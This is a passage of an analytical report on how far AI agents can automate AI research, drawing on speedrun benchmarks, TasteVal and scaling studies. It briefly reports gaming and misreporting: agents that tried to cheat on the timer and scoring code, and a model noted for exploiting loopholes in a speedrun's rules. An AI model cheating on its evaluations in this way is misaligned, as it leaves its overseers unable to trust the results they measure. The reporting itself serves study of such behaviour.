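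METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the first 77 records in April. Together they made training 31 times faster, and the easy gains tended to come first. Most of the first 20 records applied or adapted known techniques, while a third of the later ones were new inventions. Techniques taken directly from elsewhere gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones 3-fold, and inventions only 1.6-fold. There were exceptions, such as the third record, which introduced Muon, an optimizer that the developers of much larger models later adopted.

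In July, METR (2026) estimated the cost of this progress to find each AI agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more than the agent for the same money. To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken them about 142 hours and added up to a 9.8% speedup. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, and scaled its estimates up by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This figure is very uncertain and leaves out, for example, the 500 or so hours that one contributor spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas.

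The human figures only partly support the exhaustion argument. Early on, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques, a 1% speedup cost around $200. The cost then rose to about $2,500 but stayed there while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The contributors said good ideas were getting scarcer but their tools and intuitions were improving, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

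METR tested six models as agents, starting each from a record training time of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026. It gave each agent 32 H100 chips and spent up to $10,000 over five days on a single run. The agents' own scores exaggerated their progress because training times vary by chance, and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will get lucky with some. METR therefore reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times, along with the three best solutions from each $500 of spending. It also kept the timer and scoring code out of the agents' reach because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

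GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have achieved nothing. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, roughly what a person achieves with one or two records. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review their changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs," but liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds data to the chips.

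METR describes the newer models' gains as roughly log-linear into the thousands of dollars, meaning that each doubling of spending added about the same speedup. After that, the gains seem to have almost stopped. METR recalculated the horizons for human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1% of speedup, and dividing each horizon by the matching cost gives the agent's speedup at that level of spending. GPT-5.5's speedup was 0.16% after $160, 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400, so the last $7,100 added only 0.02 percentage points. Opus 4.8 had reached 1.32% after $3,300, and its curve rises to only 1.44% at $14,400, a figure extrapolated beyond the $10,000 limit.

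### The apple-picking model

A few months before these runs, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, had proposed an explanation for curves of this shape. They compare an algorithm to an apple tree. Each apple is a possible improvement, and the hardest improvements hang highest. People can reach the whole tree, but agents can reach only the lowest part, which holds a share h of the apples. For every dollar spent, people and agents each find a fixed fraction of the unpicked apples within their reach. If r_H and r_A are these rates, and x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, the share of apples left on the tree is

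h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples on the tree and pick ten times as fast per dollar as people, with money measured in units that make r_H equal to 1. For 0.22 units, agents pick 44% of the apples and people pick 20%. At 0.69 units, which is the agents' expenditure horizon, both pick 50%. Doubling that budget raises the people's share to 75% but leaves the agents' share at 50%. A week of agent work can therefore be worth as much as a week of human work even though two weeks of agent work are worth much less than two weeks of human work.

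The lab does best if it spends on agents first and switches to people once another dollar spent on agents yields no more improvement than a dollar spent on people. In the illustration, that happens at 0.22 units. People then make progress at the same proportional rate as before, so the agents have produced a single jump and no lasting acceleration. The next generation of models can get further and causes another jump. Cunningham and Shetty think overall progress might still look smooth because companies release models often and keep improving the software around them. Human discoveries also open up new work for agents, and AI helps people with their own research.

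The jumps need not get smaller. In a second version of the model, the apples that one generation picks make the next generation taller. If one generation reaches slightly higher than expected, it picks extra apples, which add to its successor's height. If they add more height than the first generation's extra reach, each gain leads to a larger one and the process sustains itself without people. This requires enough apples at the height that agents have reached. Cunningham and Shetty call this version just a proof of concept, but it means that running out of savings within each generation does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

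METR's results fit the basic model well, with agents ahead of people at low budgets and behind them at high ones. If only people pick, the share of apples picked is 1 − e^(−r_H x_H). This has the same form as the earlier example of a falling σ, but x was labor per unit of compute in that example and is total spending to date here. The apple-picking model leaves out experimental compute, which Cunningham and Shetty mention only as another possible bottleneck. Agents would plateau in this model even if compute were free, so it contains no elasticity between labor and compute that could fall.

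### From a plateau to σ

METR's curves show speedup against total spending on running the model and on GPU time. GPU time made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. An agent therefore used more labor and more compute as its run went on. If it used them in a fixed ratio, the CES function implies a steady pace of progress whatever σ is, and the total speedup would have kept rising in a straight line. A low σ therefore can't explain why the speedup flattened. Either ideas were running out, or the agents couldn't find the ones that were left. The second seems more likely, because people's costs had stayed level for so long on the same program.

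Compute doesn't seem to have been scarce either. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully because they always had 32 chips available. It expects a thriftier set-up would make each speedup cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the maximum speedup. The people had worked with far less compute, often on a single GPU, and one of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

Comparing the two groups' budgets, as Whitfill and Wu did with companies, tells us very little about σ, because one human contributor was saving personal money while the agents had no reason to save METR's. That contributor spent about $3,000 on GPU time for 18 records, or under $170 each. At METR's wage, the labor for a typical record cost about $3,600, so labor was about 95% of the human cost but only 10–30% of the agents'. Agents are much cheaper than people, and labor's share of the budget fell, as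 it would if σ were below 1.

A trial with several levels of labor, like the one outlined for research teams, would be cheap to run on the speedrun. Each agent would get 1, 10 or 100 times the usual number of tokens for thinking, and either the usual number of training runs or ten times as many. One training run takes about 0.19 GPU-hours, so a thousand would take about 190 GPU-hours. If agents with more of both inputs still stalled at the same speedup, the limit would be the ideas the model can find. If extra thinking helped only the agents with more training runs, labor and compute would be strong complements.

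Showing that σ falls would be harder, because the benefit of extra thinking would have to shrink faster than any constant σ implies. In the earlier example, this became clear only when output was within 1% of its ceiling. METR would struggle to measure such small differences, since it needed dozens of reruns to confirm speedups of around 1%. An easier first step would be to publish token and GPU costs separately for each point on the existing curves, which would at least show whether the mix of the two changed as progress slowed.

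A plateau can also come from how agents work together. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a single agent made no progress in 100 experiments on an already optimized training program, while a coordinated team found seven improvements. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for automating the later stages of model training, the clearest limit was that the agents' ideas were too similar.

### Stronger models and fresh savings

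A newer model may easily find savings that its predecessor can't. In 2025, the agents tested in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* struggled even to reproduce known NanoGPT improvements. By July 2026, METR's best agents were finding small new ones. Lower prices alone wouldn't explain this change. METR (2026) points out in a companion note that if the relative costs of reaching different scores were the same for all models, a new generation would reach every score for the same fraction of the old price. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real speedup at any budget METR tried, so the newer models seem able to find speedups that the older ones can't.

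Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run larger trials on a different track of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time and mainly allows changes to the optimizer and its settings. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in spring, using some 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Opus cut the number of steps to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. But the agents mostly tuned and combined existing methods, and they needed new human records to keep improving. When Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent beat the baseline.

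A later trial, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 18 models, several of them newer than any that METR had tested. The agents had no internet access and started from a program that needed 3,290 training steps. The best human result at the time was 2,600. The table below shows five models from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which lists the results after one day and at the end of each model's best run.

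| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run (days) | Share of gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, got further in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three. Its returns diminished, from 280 steps removed on the first day to an average of 37 a day after that. But it removed another 284 steps over those later days, so a one-day trial would have missed half of its progress. According to the LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 also leads on a speedrun for training an image classifier, though it is just as good at exploiting loopholes in the rules.

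The percentages make these results look like stronger evidence of new discoveries than they are. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and it attributes much of the gap between models to how well they ran and interpreted experiments. The agents were repeating progress that people had already made, and the newer models may have seen some of the human records in training. Prime Intellect also extended only the promising runs, which favors the leaders in the final column. And fewer steps save compute only if the new optimizer doesn't use much more compute per step.

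New savings can also become available, because a new algorithm creates new things to optimize. In the same trial, Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had abandoned before the rest of the program changed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, removed two components that had contributed to its previous record after a new technique made them useless.

In *A-Train*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent rewrite entire training programs for small language and speech models, changing both the code and the learning algorithm. In the four searches that each targeted one model and one type of chip, the rewritten programs trained 3.8 to 14.1 times as fast as well-tuned standard ones on the main test data. METR's agents achieved an improvement of 1–1.5%. The tasks differ, but the contrast supports the idea that easy savings run out, since the agents found large savings in general-purpose code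 and very small ones in a program that people had polished for two years. The code inside leading AI companies is probably more polished than the first and less polished than the second. Cunningham and Shetty cite AlphaEvolve, a Google system that made an important part of the Gemini training code 23% faster.

The order in which the savings came was mixed. On a data-center chip, cutting waste and speeding up the basic operations made training 5.2 times as fast on the data used to guide the search, and everything the agent did afterward raised this only to 7.0. On a consumer graphics card, similar early steps gave a factor of 7.4. The agent then moved much of the arithmetic to less precise 8-bit numbers, which raised the factor to 30. Further changes, including a move to 4-bit numbers for part of the calculation, took it to 44. (On new data, the finished program was 11.6 times as fast.)

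Moving to 4-bit numbers created a new problem, which the agent also solved. Each group of 16 values shares a scale, so one large value can cause large rounding errors in the other 15. The agent cut the error from 25% to 9.3% by sorting the values by size before grouping them, a step that wasn't needed before the move to 4-bit numbers.

There are also new savings to find whenever the model design changes, but some of them only recover what researchers had already achieved on the old design. The program that the agent had optimized for one model crashed immediately on two models from another family. Another program, which the agent had designed to adapt to unfamiliar models, ran at 0.36 times the speed of ordinary code on one of those two.

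If each generation of models can find savings that the last one missed, a σ measured with today's agents will be too low for a period when new generations arrive quickly. But even stronger models can't get past hard limits, and nobody knows how much of the remaining potential for savings is subject to such limits.

Chen and colleagues' cost figures suggest a more direct way to test whether labor is becoming a poorer substitute for compute. In the search on the data-center chip, they spent $102 on the coding agent and used 23 GPU-hours for testing. Over 100 training runs, the faster program would save 60 to 134 GPU-hours after subtracting the testing, or one GPU-hour for about every $0.80 to $1.70 of AI labor. σ describes how quickly this exchange rate worsens as a lab uses more labor per unit of compute, so recording the rate at each stage of a search would be more informative than a curve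 of total spending. The number of runs would have to stay the same throughout, because the agent has to write the program only once. Over 1,000 runs, the same program would cost less than a tenth as much per GPU-hour saved.

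## AI systems choosing which experiments to run

The speedrun agents saved compute mainly by reducing how much each training run used. Researchers can also save compute by running fewer experiments, if they choose the informative ones and can guess how the others would turn out. Both tasks take labor, and AI systems got so much better at them during 2026 that their progress is the strongest current evidence against a falling σ.

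### How TasteVal measures efficiency

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results once someone else has chosen the problem. Its eight open-ended tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret but published another that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher picks 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them will predict well-written text in all nine.

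Two agents split the work, so that choosing experiments is tested separately from programming. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results, and the model then proposes the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours in total. The 24 human experts, at least two for each task, worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. The best expert attempt at each task serves as the baseline.

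The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much compute a model and the experts need to reach the same score. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn take the weaker run's final score and find when the stronger run first reached it. If a model took 20 hours to reach the best expert's final score after 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. If the expert took 10 hours to reach a model's final score after 40 hours, the model's multiplier is 0.25. They first compare the oldest and newest models with GPT-4 or Opus 5.0, then convert the result.

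| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The intervals in the table are wide because results vary widely between tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

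Final scores rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no significant acceleration. The difference probably arises because, late in a run, a lot of extra compute improves the score only slightly. If each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score, a model that is 0.12 ahead looks 2.3 times as efficient. The compute multiplier is still the more relevant figure for σ, but a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that the research makes 2.3 times as much progress.

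### More effective compute or easier substitution

Jaffe and Sherburn treat doubling a researcher's taste as equivalent to doubling compute. In the CES function, this replaces K with M × K, where M is the multiplier. A higher multiplier therefore raises any ceiling proportionally but does not by itself raise σ. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, a multiplier of 2.3 would raise the ceiling from 2 times today's pace to 4.6 times.

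If M kept growing, compute might never become the bottleneck, however low σ was. Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate this with the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues. They assume that AI directs all experiments, that no research money goes to people, and that the TasteVal trend carries over to frontier research. For most plausible values of the return to better researchers, progress then sustains itself under almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers. A fall in σ would hardly matter under these assumptions, because it works by changing how much labor and compute each contribute.

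This requires complete automation. If people still account for a third of a lab's research budget, progress sustains itself only when the return to better researchers is in the upper half of its plausible range, and never once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. OpenAI was already spending well above that share on research compute in 2024.

One can learn about σ itself by holding compute fixed and having the same model think more. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with Opus 5.0. Its multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. They then built a version that had to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, and its total cost was 53% higher. It often predicted numerical results before seeing them and listed in advance what would make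 it stop a run.

These four settings are in principle just enough to detect a falling σ, because the steps between them give three successive rates at which thinking replaces compute. But the data are too noisy to show whether σ falls. The 95% interval for the 1.38 figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all. Most of the noise comes from differences between tasks, so a better trial would need many more than eight tasks.

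### How far the result carries over

TasteVal's experiments fit on one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Frontier experiments are rarely so small or so quick to score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so the models had to work out their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but the drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had known the rule.

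The multiplier also applies to experiments that run one after another. A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip, which doesn't imply that half as many chips could produce it in the original time. A company that runs hundreds of experiments at once has fewer chances to learn from one before starting the next. Jaffe and Sherburn think efficiency with parallel experiments is probably growing even faster, but they have not measured it.

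As on the NanoGPT speedrun, the gains came from tuning and combining known methods. An AI reviewer classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no newly invented components, but it found none in the experts' submissions either. If the trend depends on combining known methods, it could slow abruptly once there are none left to combine.

The models also have an obvious but fixable weakness. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

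### Judging ideas without running them

TasteVal lets a researcher learn from each experiment before choosing the next. In other studies, models judge ideas before anyone has tested them, and the results are much less consistent.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas compared in the same paper had won on more benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training scored about 50%. A model had to answer correctly with the two ideas in either order, so independent random guesses would have scored 25%. On 45 pairs about language models, the system got 29 right, while panels of five experts got 22. On 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas,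 it got 21 right, which could be luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports similar gains from training, with small fine-tuned models matching or beating frontier ones.

An accuracy of 77% saves less compute than it might seem to. Suppose one idea in twenty works, and a lab thinks of ideas in pairs and tests only the one the system prefers. The lab then needs about 13 tests for each success instead of 20, or about 16 with the 64% accuracy on unpublished ideas.

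In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compare models with the company's researchers at choosing what to do next. They found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, judged which step was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step to the researcher's 51% of the time, and that of a later model, Mythos Preview, 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, however, the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold for Mythos Preview, it would choose better than the researchers overall only when they chose badly more than two thirds of the time.

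Models also fall short of people at predicting which AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this on 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time, and the models agreed less often. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair. According to a reply on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, the researchers agreed more often than chance only after discussing the proposals, which the models could not do.

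These results differ partly because the studies define a right answer differently. TasteVal and Wen and colleagues use measured results, whereas TASTE uses researchers' preferences, and a model can be right when it disagrees with researchers. Training also matters, since GPT-4.1 improved from 52% to 77% after seeing thousands of past outcomes, and nobody has a similar record for safety proposals that no one has carried out. But the biggest difference is probably that a model in TasteVal can learn from a wrong guess, after wasting part of its budget, while the other tests allow only one guess. If so, much of the saving in TasteVal comes from learning quickly through experiments that use little compute, and it might be smaller where every experiment is slow and uses a lot of compute.

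AI systems seem to be worse at choosing problems than at designing experiments, and TasteVal doesn't cover problem choice. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better political science studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with what AI researchers went on to publish. The proposals match the broad directions but fall far short on concrete approaches, although the published approaches aren't necessarily the ones that would have worked best.

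### How much selection can save

If one tested idea in twenty works, perfect selection can cut the compute a lab spends on searching by at most a factor of twenty, because the lab still has to run each idea that works. Confirming one of those ideas at full size may take more compute than the whole search. If the experts in TasteVal had a success rate of one in twenty, and models saved compute only by selecting better, the current trend would take the models from a multiplier of 2.3 to the limit of 20 in about nine months.

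Better experiment design can exceed this limit because it also gets more from each run. A researcher can try an idea on a smaller model, answer several questions with one run, or choose a test whose result is hard to predict. A pass-or-fail test is most informative when both results are equally likely. It then provides about 3.5 times as many bits of information as a test with a one-in-twenty chance of success. The compute multiplier includes these savings because it measures the compute needed to reach a given score, not the share of ideas that work. It therefore has no built-in limit of 20, though nobody knows what its limit is.

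The limit also assumes that all working ideas are equally good. Suppose instead that before each run, a researcher thinks of several ideas, knows which is best, and runs only that one. The table shows the average gain per run, relative to running ideas at random, for three possible distributions of idea value. In the Pareto case, each time the value doubles, the share of ideas at least that good falls to a quarter of what it was.

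| Ideas considered per run | One in twenty works, all equally good | Exponential distribution | Pareto distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 7.5 | 28 |

Thinking of ideas takes labor and running them takes compute, so each column implies a value of σ. When all working ideas are equally good, σ falls from 0.46 at ten ideas per run to 0.19 at a hundred. This is the same function as in the earlier example of savings that run out, but in different units. With an exponential distribution, where very good ideas are rare, σ rises from 0.71 to 0.81. With a Pareto distribution, where a few ideas are far better than the rest, it stays at about 1. Whether the gains from selection run out therefore depends on the same condition as Jones's argument for a high σ.

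### Where thought can replace testing

The table assumes that the researcher can tell which idea is best without running any of them. In a draft essay, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham argues that how far this is possible depends on the problem. He pictures the possible choices as points on a landscape whose heights a researcher can learn only by testing. If the landscape is random, testing one point reveals nothing about the others, and intelligence is useful only for remembering what one has already tried. Discovering new planets or viruses is like this. In such cases, a researcher would have to run all the ideas, instead of just thinking of them, to get the gains in the table.

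In a rugged landscape, only nearby choices give similar results. A simple rule is enough to extrapolate from the nearest tests, so extra intelligence again adds little. In a regular landscape, a hidden pattern connects distant points, and a clever researcher can use every past result to predict new ones. Protein folding was a problem of this kind, and Cunningham expects optimizing algorithms to be one too. If so, extra intelligence would help more with AI research, at least the part that consists of improving algorithms.

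The essay draws no conclusion about σ. For its argument to imply a falling σ, labor must first use up the savings on questions whose answers follow a pattern, leaving mostly the compute spent on questions whose answers are random. Suppose half of a lab's compute goes to each kind. Ten times the thinking cuts the compute needed for the patterned half to a tenth but saves nothing on the random half. The lab then needs 55% of its original compute for the same progress, and with a hundred times the thinking it needs 50.5%. σ falls from 0.75 at the start to 0.55 and then to about 0.5. If every question's answer followed a pattern, σ would be 1 throughout.

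So σ can fall even if the mix of questions stays the same, though in this example it falls only a little. For it to fall further, the mix would have to shift toward random questions as labor increased, which could happen if labs answered the predictable questions first. But if the mix shifted only because the field was getting older, it would also shift at labs with few researchers, and the cause would be a heavier weight on compute or scarcer ideas.

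The part of the search space where results are predictable can also grow. When results follow a pattern, each experiment improves predictions about others, and a stronger model may notice patterns that an earlier one missed. TasteVal offers some support for this. In the last 10 of their 40 hours, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their test score, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, given the earlier results in the same run. Predicting that each score will match the previous one gives an error of 0.61 on their scale. An error of at least 0.21 is unavoidable, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October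 2030.

That forecast assumes much of its conclusion. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a curve that must eventually reach 0.21, the error that would remain if everything except chance variation between repeats were predictable. But a landscape can be random even if repeating an experiment always gives the same result. If the random part is large, the models' errors will level off well above 0.21, and the 2026 data can't yet distinguish that from steady improvement.

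## Algorithmic improvements that pay off only in large models

The second proposed reason for a falling σ is that some algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. A small experiment understates their benefit or even shows a loss, so researchers can't save compute by using it to predict the results of a large run.

### Curves that cross

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. As training compute rises, loss falls toward a floor that reflects how unpredictable language is. The loss above that floor roughly follows a power law, a × T^(−b), where T is training compute, a sets the height of the curve and b sets how fast it falls.

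Researchers express the benefit of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new one needs. If both methods have the same b, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has a larger b, the gain grows with T, so the method is a scale-dependent improvement.

Suppose the excess loss is T^(−0.10) with the old method and 1.2 × T^(−0.15) with the new one, where T = 1 is a small test run.

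| Size of run (T) | Excess loss, old method | Excess loss, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 30 |

A lab that ran only the smallest test would reject a method that makes its largest runs 30 times as efficient. A lab that also tested at T = 10 would see the new method's disadvantage shrink from 20% to 7%, and could extend both curves to predict that they cross at about T = 38. This prediction requires accurate measurements. If chance and imperfect tuning shift each loss by about 1%, the gap is clearly narrowing, but if they shift it by 5%, these errors alone could easily make the gap appear to narrow. Careful tuning takes labor, so crossing curves can make labor more valuable, as long as extrapolation works.

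Measured scaling curves do cross, and the clearest examples involve training data. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better when trained on 36 repetitions of a Wikipedia-derived dataset than on 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 was clearly better. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes datasets that do better at 150 million parameters but worse at 1 billion, and recommends fitting curves across several model sizes instead of relying on one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites a similar result for filtering out low-quality text, which helps small runs but, with enough compute, does worse than no filtering.

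### Where a decade of gains came from

One study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates which algorithms were responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They swapped older components into a small Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the newer components helped only a little. A newer activation function made training 1.17 times as efficient, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44 times, and changes to the learning-rate schedule less than 1.05 times. The largest gains, from a better optimizer and from moving the normalization step, were each a little under twofold.

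The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate effects of four components predicted a gain of about 3.5x, but reverting all four together showed a gain of only 1.33x. Multiplying the gains from different methods therefore overstates their combined effect.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. They trained both designs at many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each. The exponent b was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with older components and 0.093 for a modern one. Switching to the Transformer steepened the curve a lot, but the later refinements barely changed it.

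In training runs of about 10^15 arithmetic operations, the modern Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the training budget for 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from replacing the LSTM with even the older Transformer.

The other strongly scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan scaling, a rule from 2020, put most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases data about as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference from the published Chinchilla formula instead of training models. Their equation gives a gain of 3.7 at the 2023 budget and about 18 at 10^24 operations. At 10^19 it gives almost none, so someone who compared the rules only at that scale would have concluded that the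 choice didn't matter.

The paper accounts for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, although its abstract gives 6,930-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer makes up 72% of the 3,360-fold gain, and the two scale-dependent changes together make up 88%. For training runs fixed at 10^16 operations, the paper estimates that progress over the decade could have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

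The frontier figure is very uncertain, because the experiments used small runs and the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond them. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the measured losses at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Few people have studied how LSTMs scale, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

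The study may also understate scale dependence. It counts mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token, as a fixed twofold gain. Forethought cites later papers that estimate that this gain is 7-fold or 20-fold in large runs and grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on better data, which could change their conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most software progress might come from better data, and relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to an order of magnitude. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that compute drove most progress at the frontier, but it finds the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. This is hard to reconcile with slow progress in small models, unless data explains the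 difference.

There have also been very few big scale-dependent changes. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on the same study, summarizes improvements to the core learning algorithm as the Transformer plus maybe another tenfold improvement since 2018. Because one invention dominates, past progress is a weak guide to what researchers will find next.

### Tests at two sizes

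In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted algorithmic advances into two groups. Compute-independent advances help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones help little or even hurt at low compute but help a lot at high compute. From published results, they estimated gains of 20–50× from the Transformer and 7–11× from mixture-of-experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7× each from layer normalization and rotary position encoding, which they classed as compute-independent.

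They then trained GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Multi-query and sparse attention use fewer computing resources than standard attention, the operation a Transformer uses to relate each token to others.

| Method | Classed as | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
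| Sparse attention | compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |

These results only weakly support the classification, although Sanderson and colleagues count them in its favor. The compute-dependent methods rose only to about the level of the baseline, so the tests never showed the large benefit that defines the group. The compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage in the larger model, so their benefit also depended on scale, but in the opposite direction. The two model sizes differ by a factor of about two, and fitting a reliable slope takes a much wider range. FlashAttention performs the same calculation as ordinary attention, only faster, so its true gain on this measure is 1, and its measured gain of 1.06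 gives some idea of the noise.

The figures for the larger model also conflict. Both compute-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, which under the study's definition means a gain of at least 1. Multi-query attention is an odd test case, since its main benefit is to make finished models cheaper to run. The study did not test the Transformer against older designs and left out mixture-of-experts, so the classification of the biggest advances depends on published results.

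### Whether finding them takes large runs

Henry Josephson, who co-wrote that study, applies it to the software intelligence explosion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). Josephson argues that an explosion is harder because the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Inferring a falling σ from this takes several steps, and the evidence covers only the first two.

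| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Some improvements help more in larger runs | Shown in small experiments for the Transformer; its size at the frontier is an extrapolation |
| Small tests miss or misrank some of them | Shown for choices of training data, but not for the Transformer |
| More labor can't fix this by extrapolating from small runs | Assumed |
| Researchers find the improvements visible in small runs first | Assumed |
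| The remaining improvements depend more on large runs, so σ falls | Follows only if the assumptions hold and small runs don't keep revealing new improvements |

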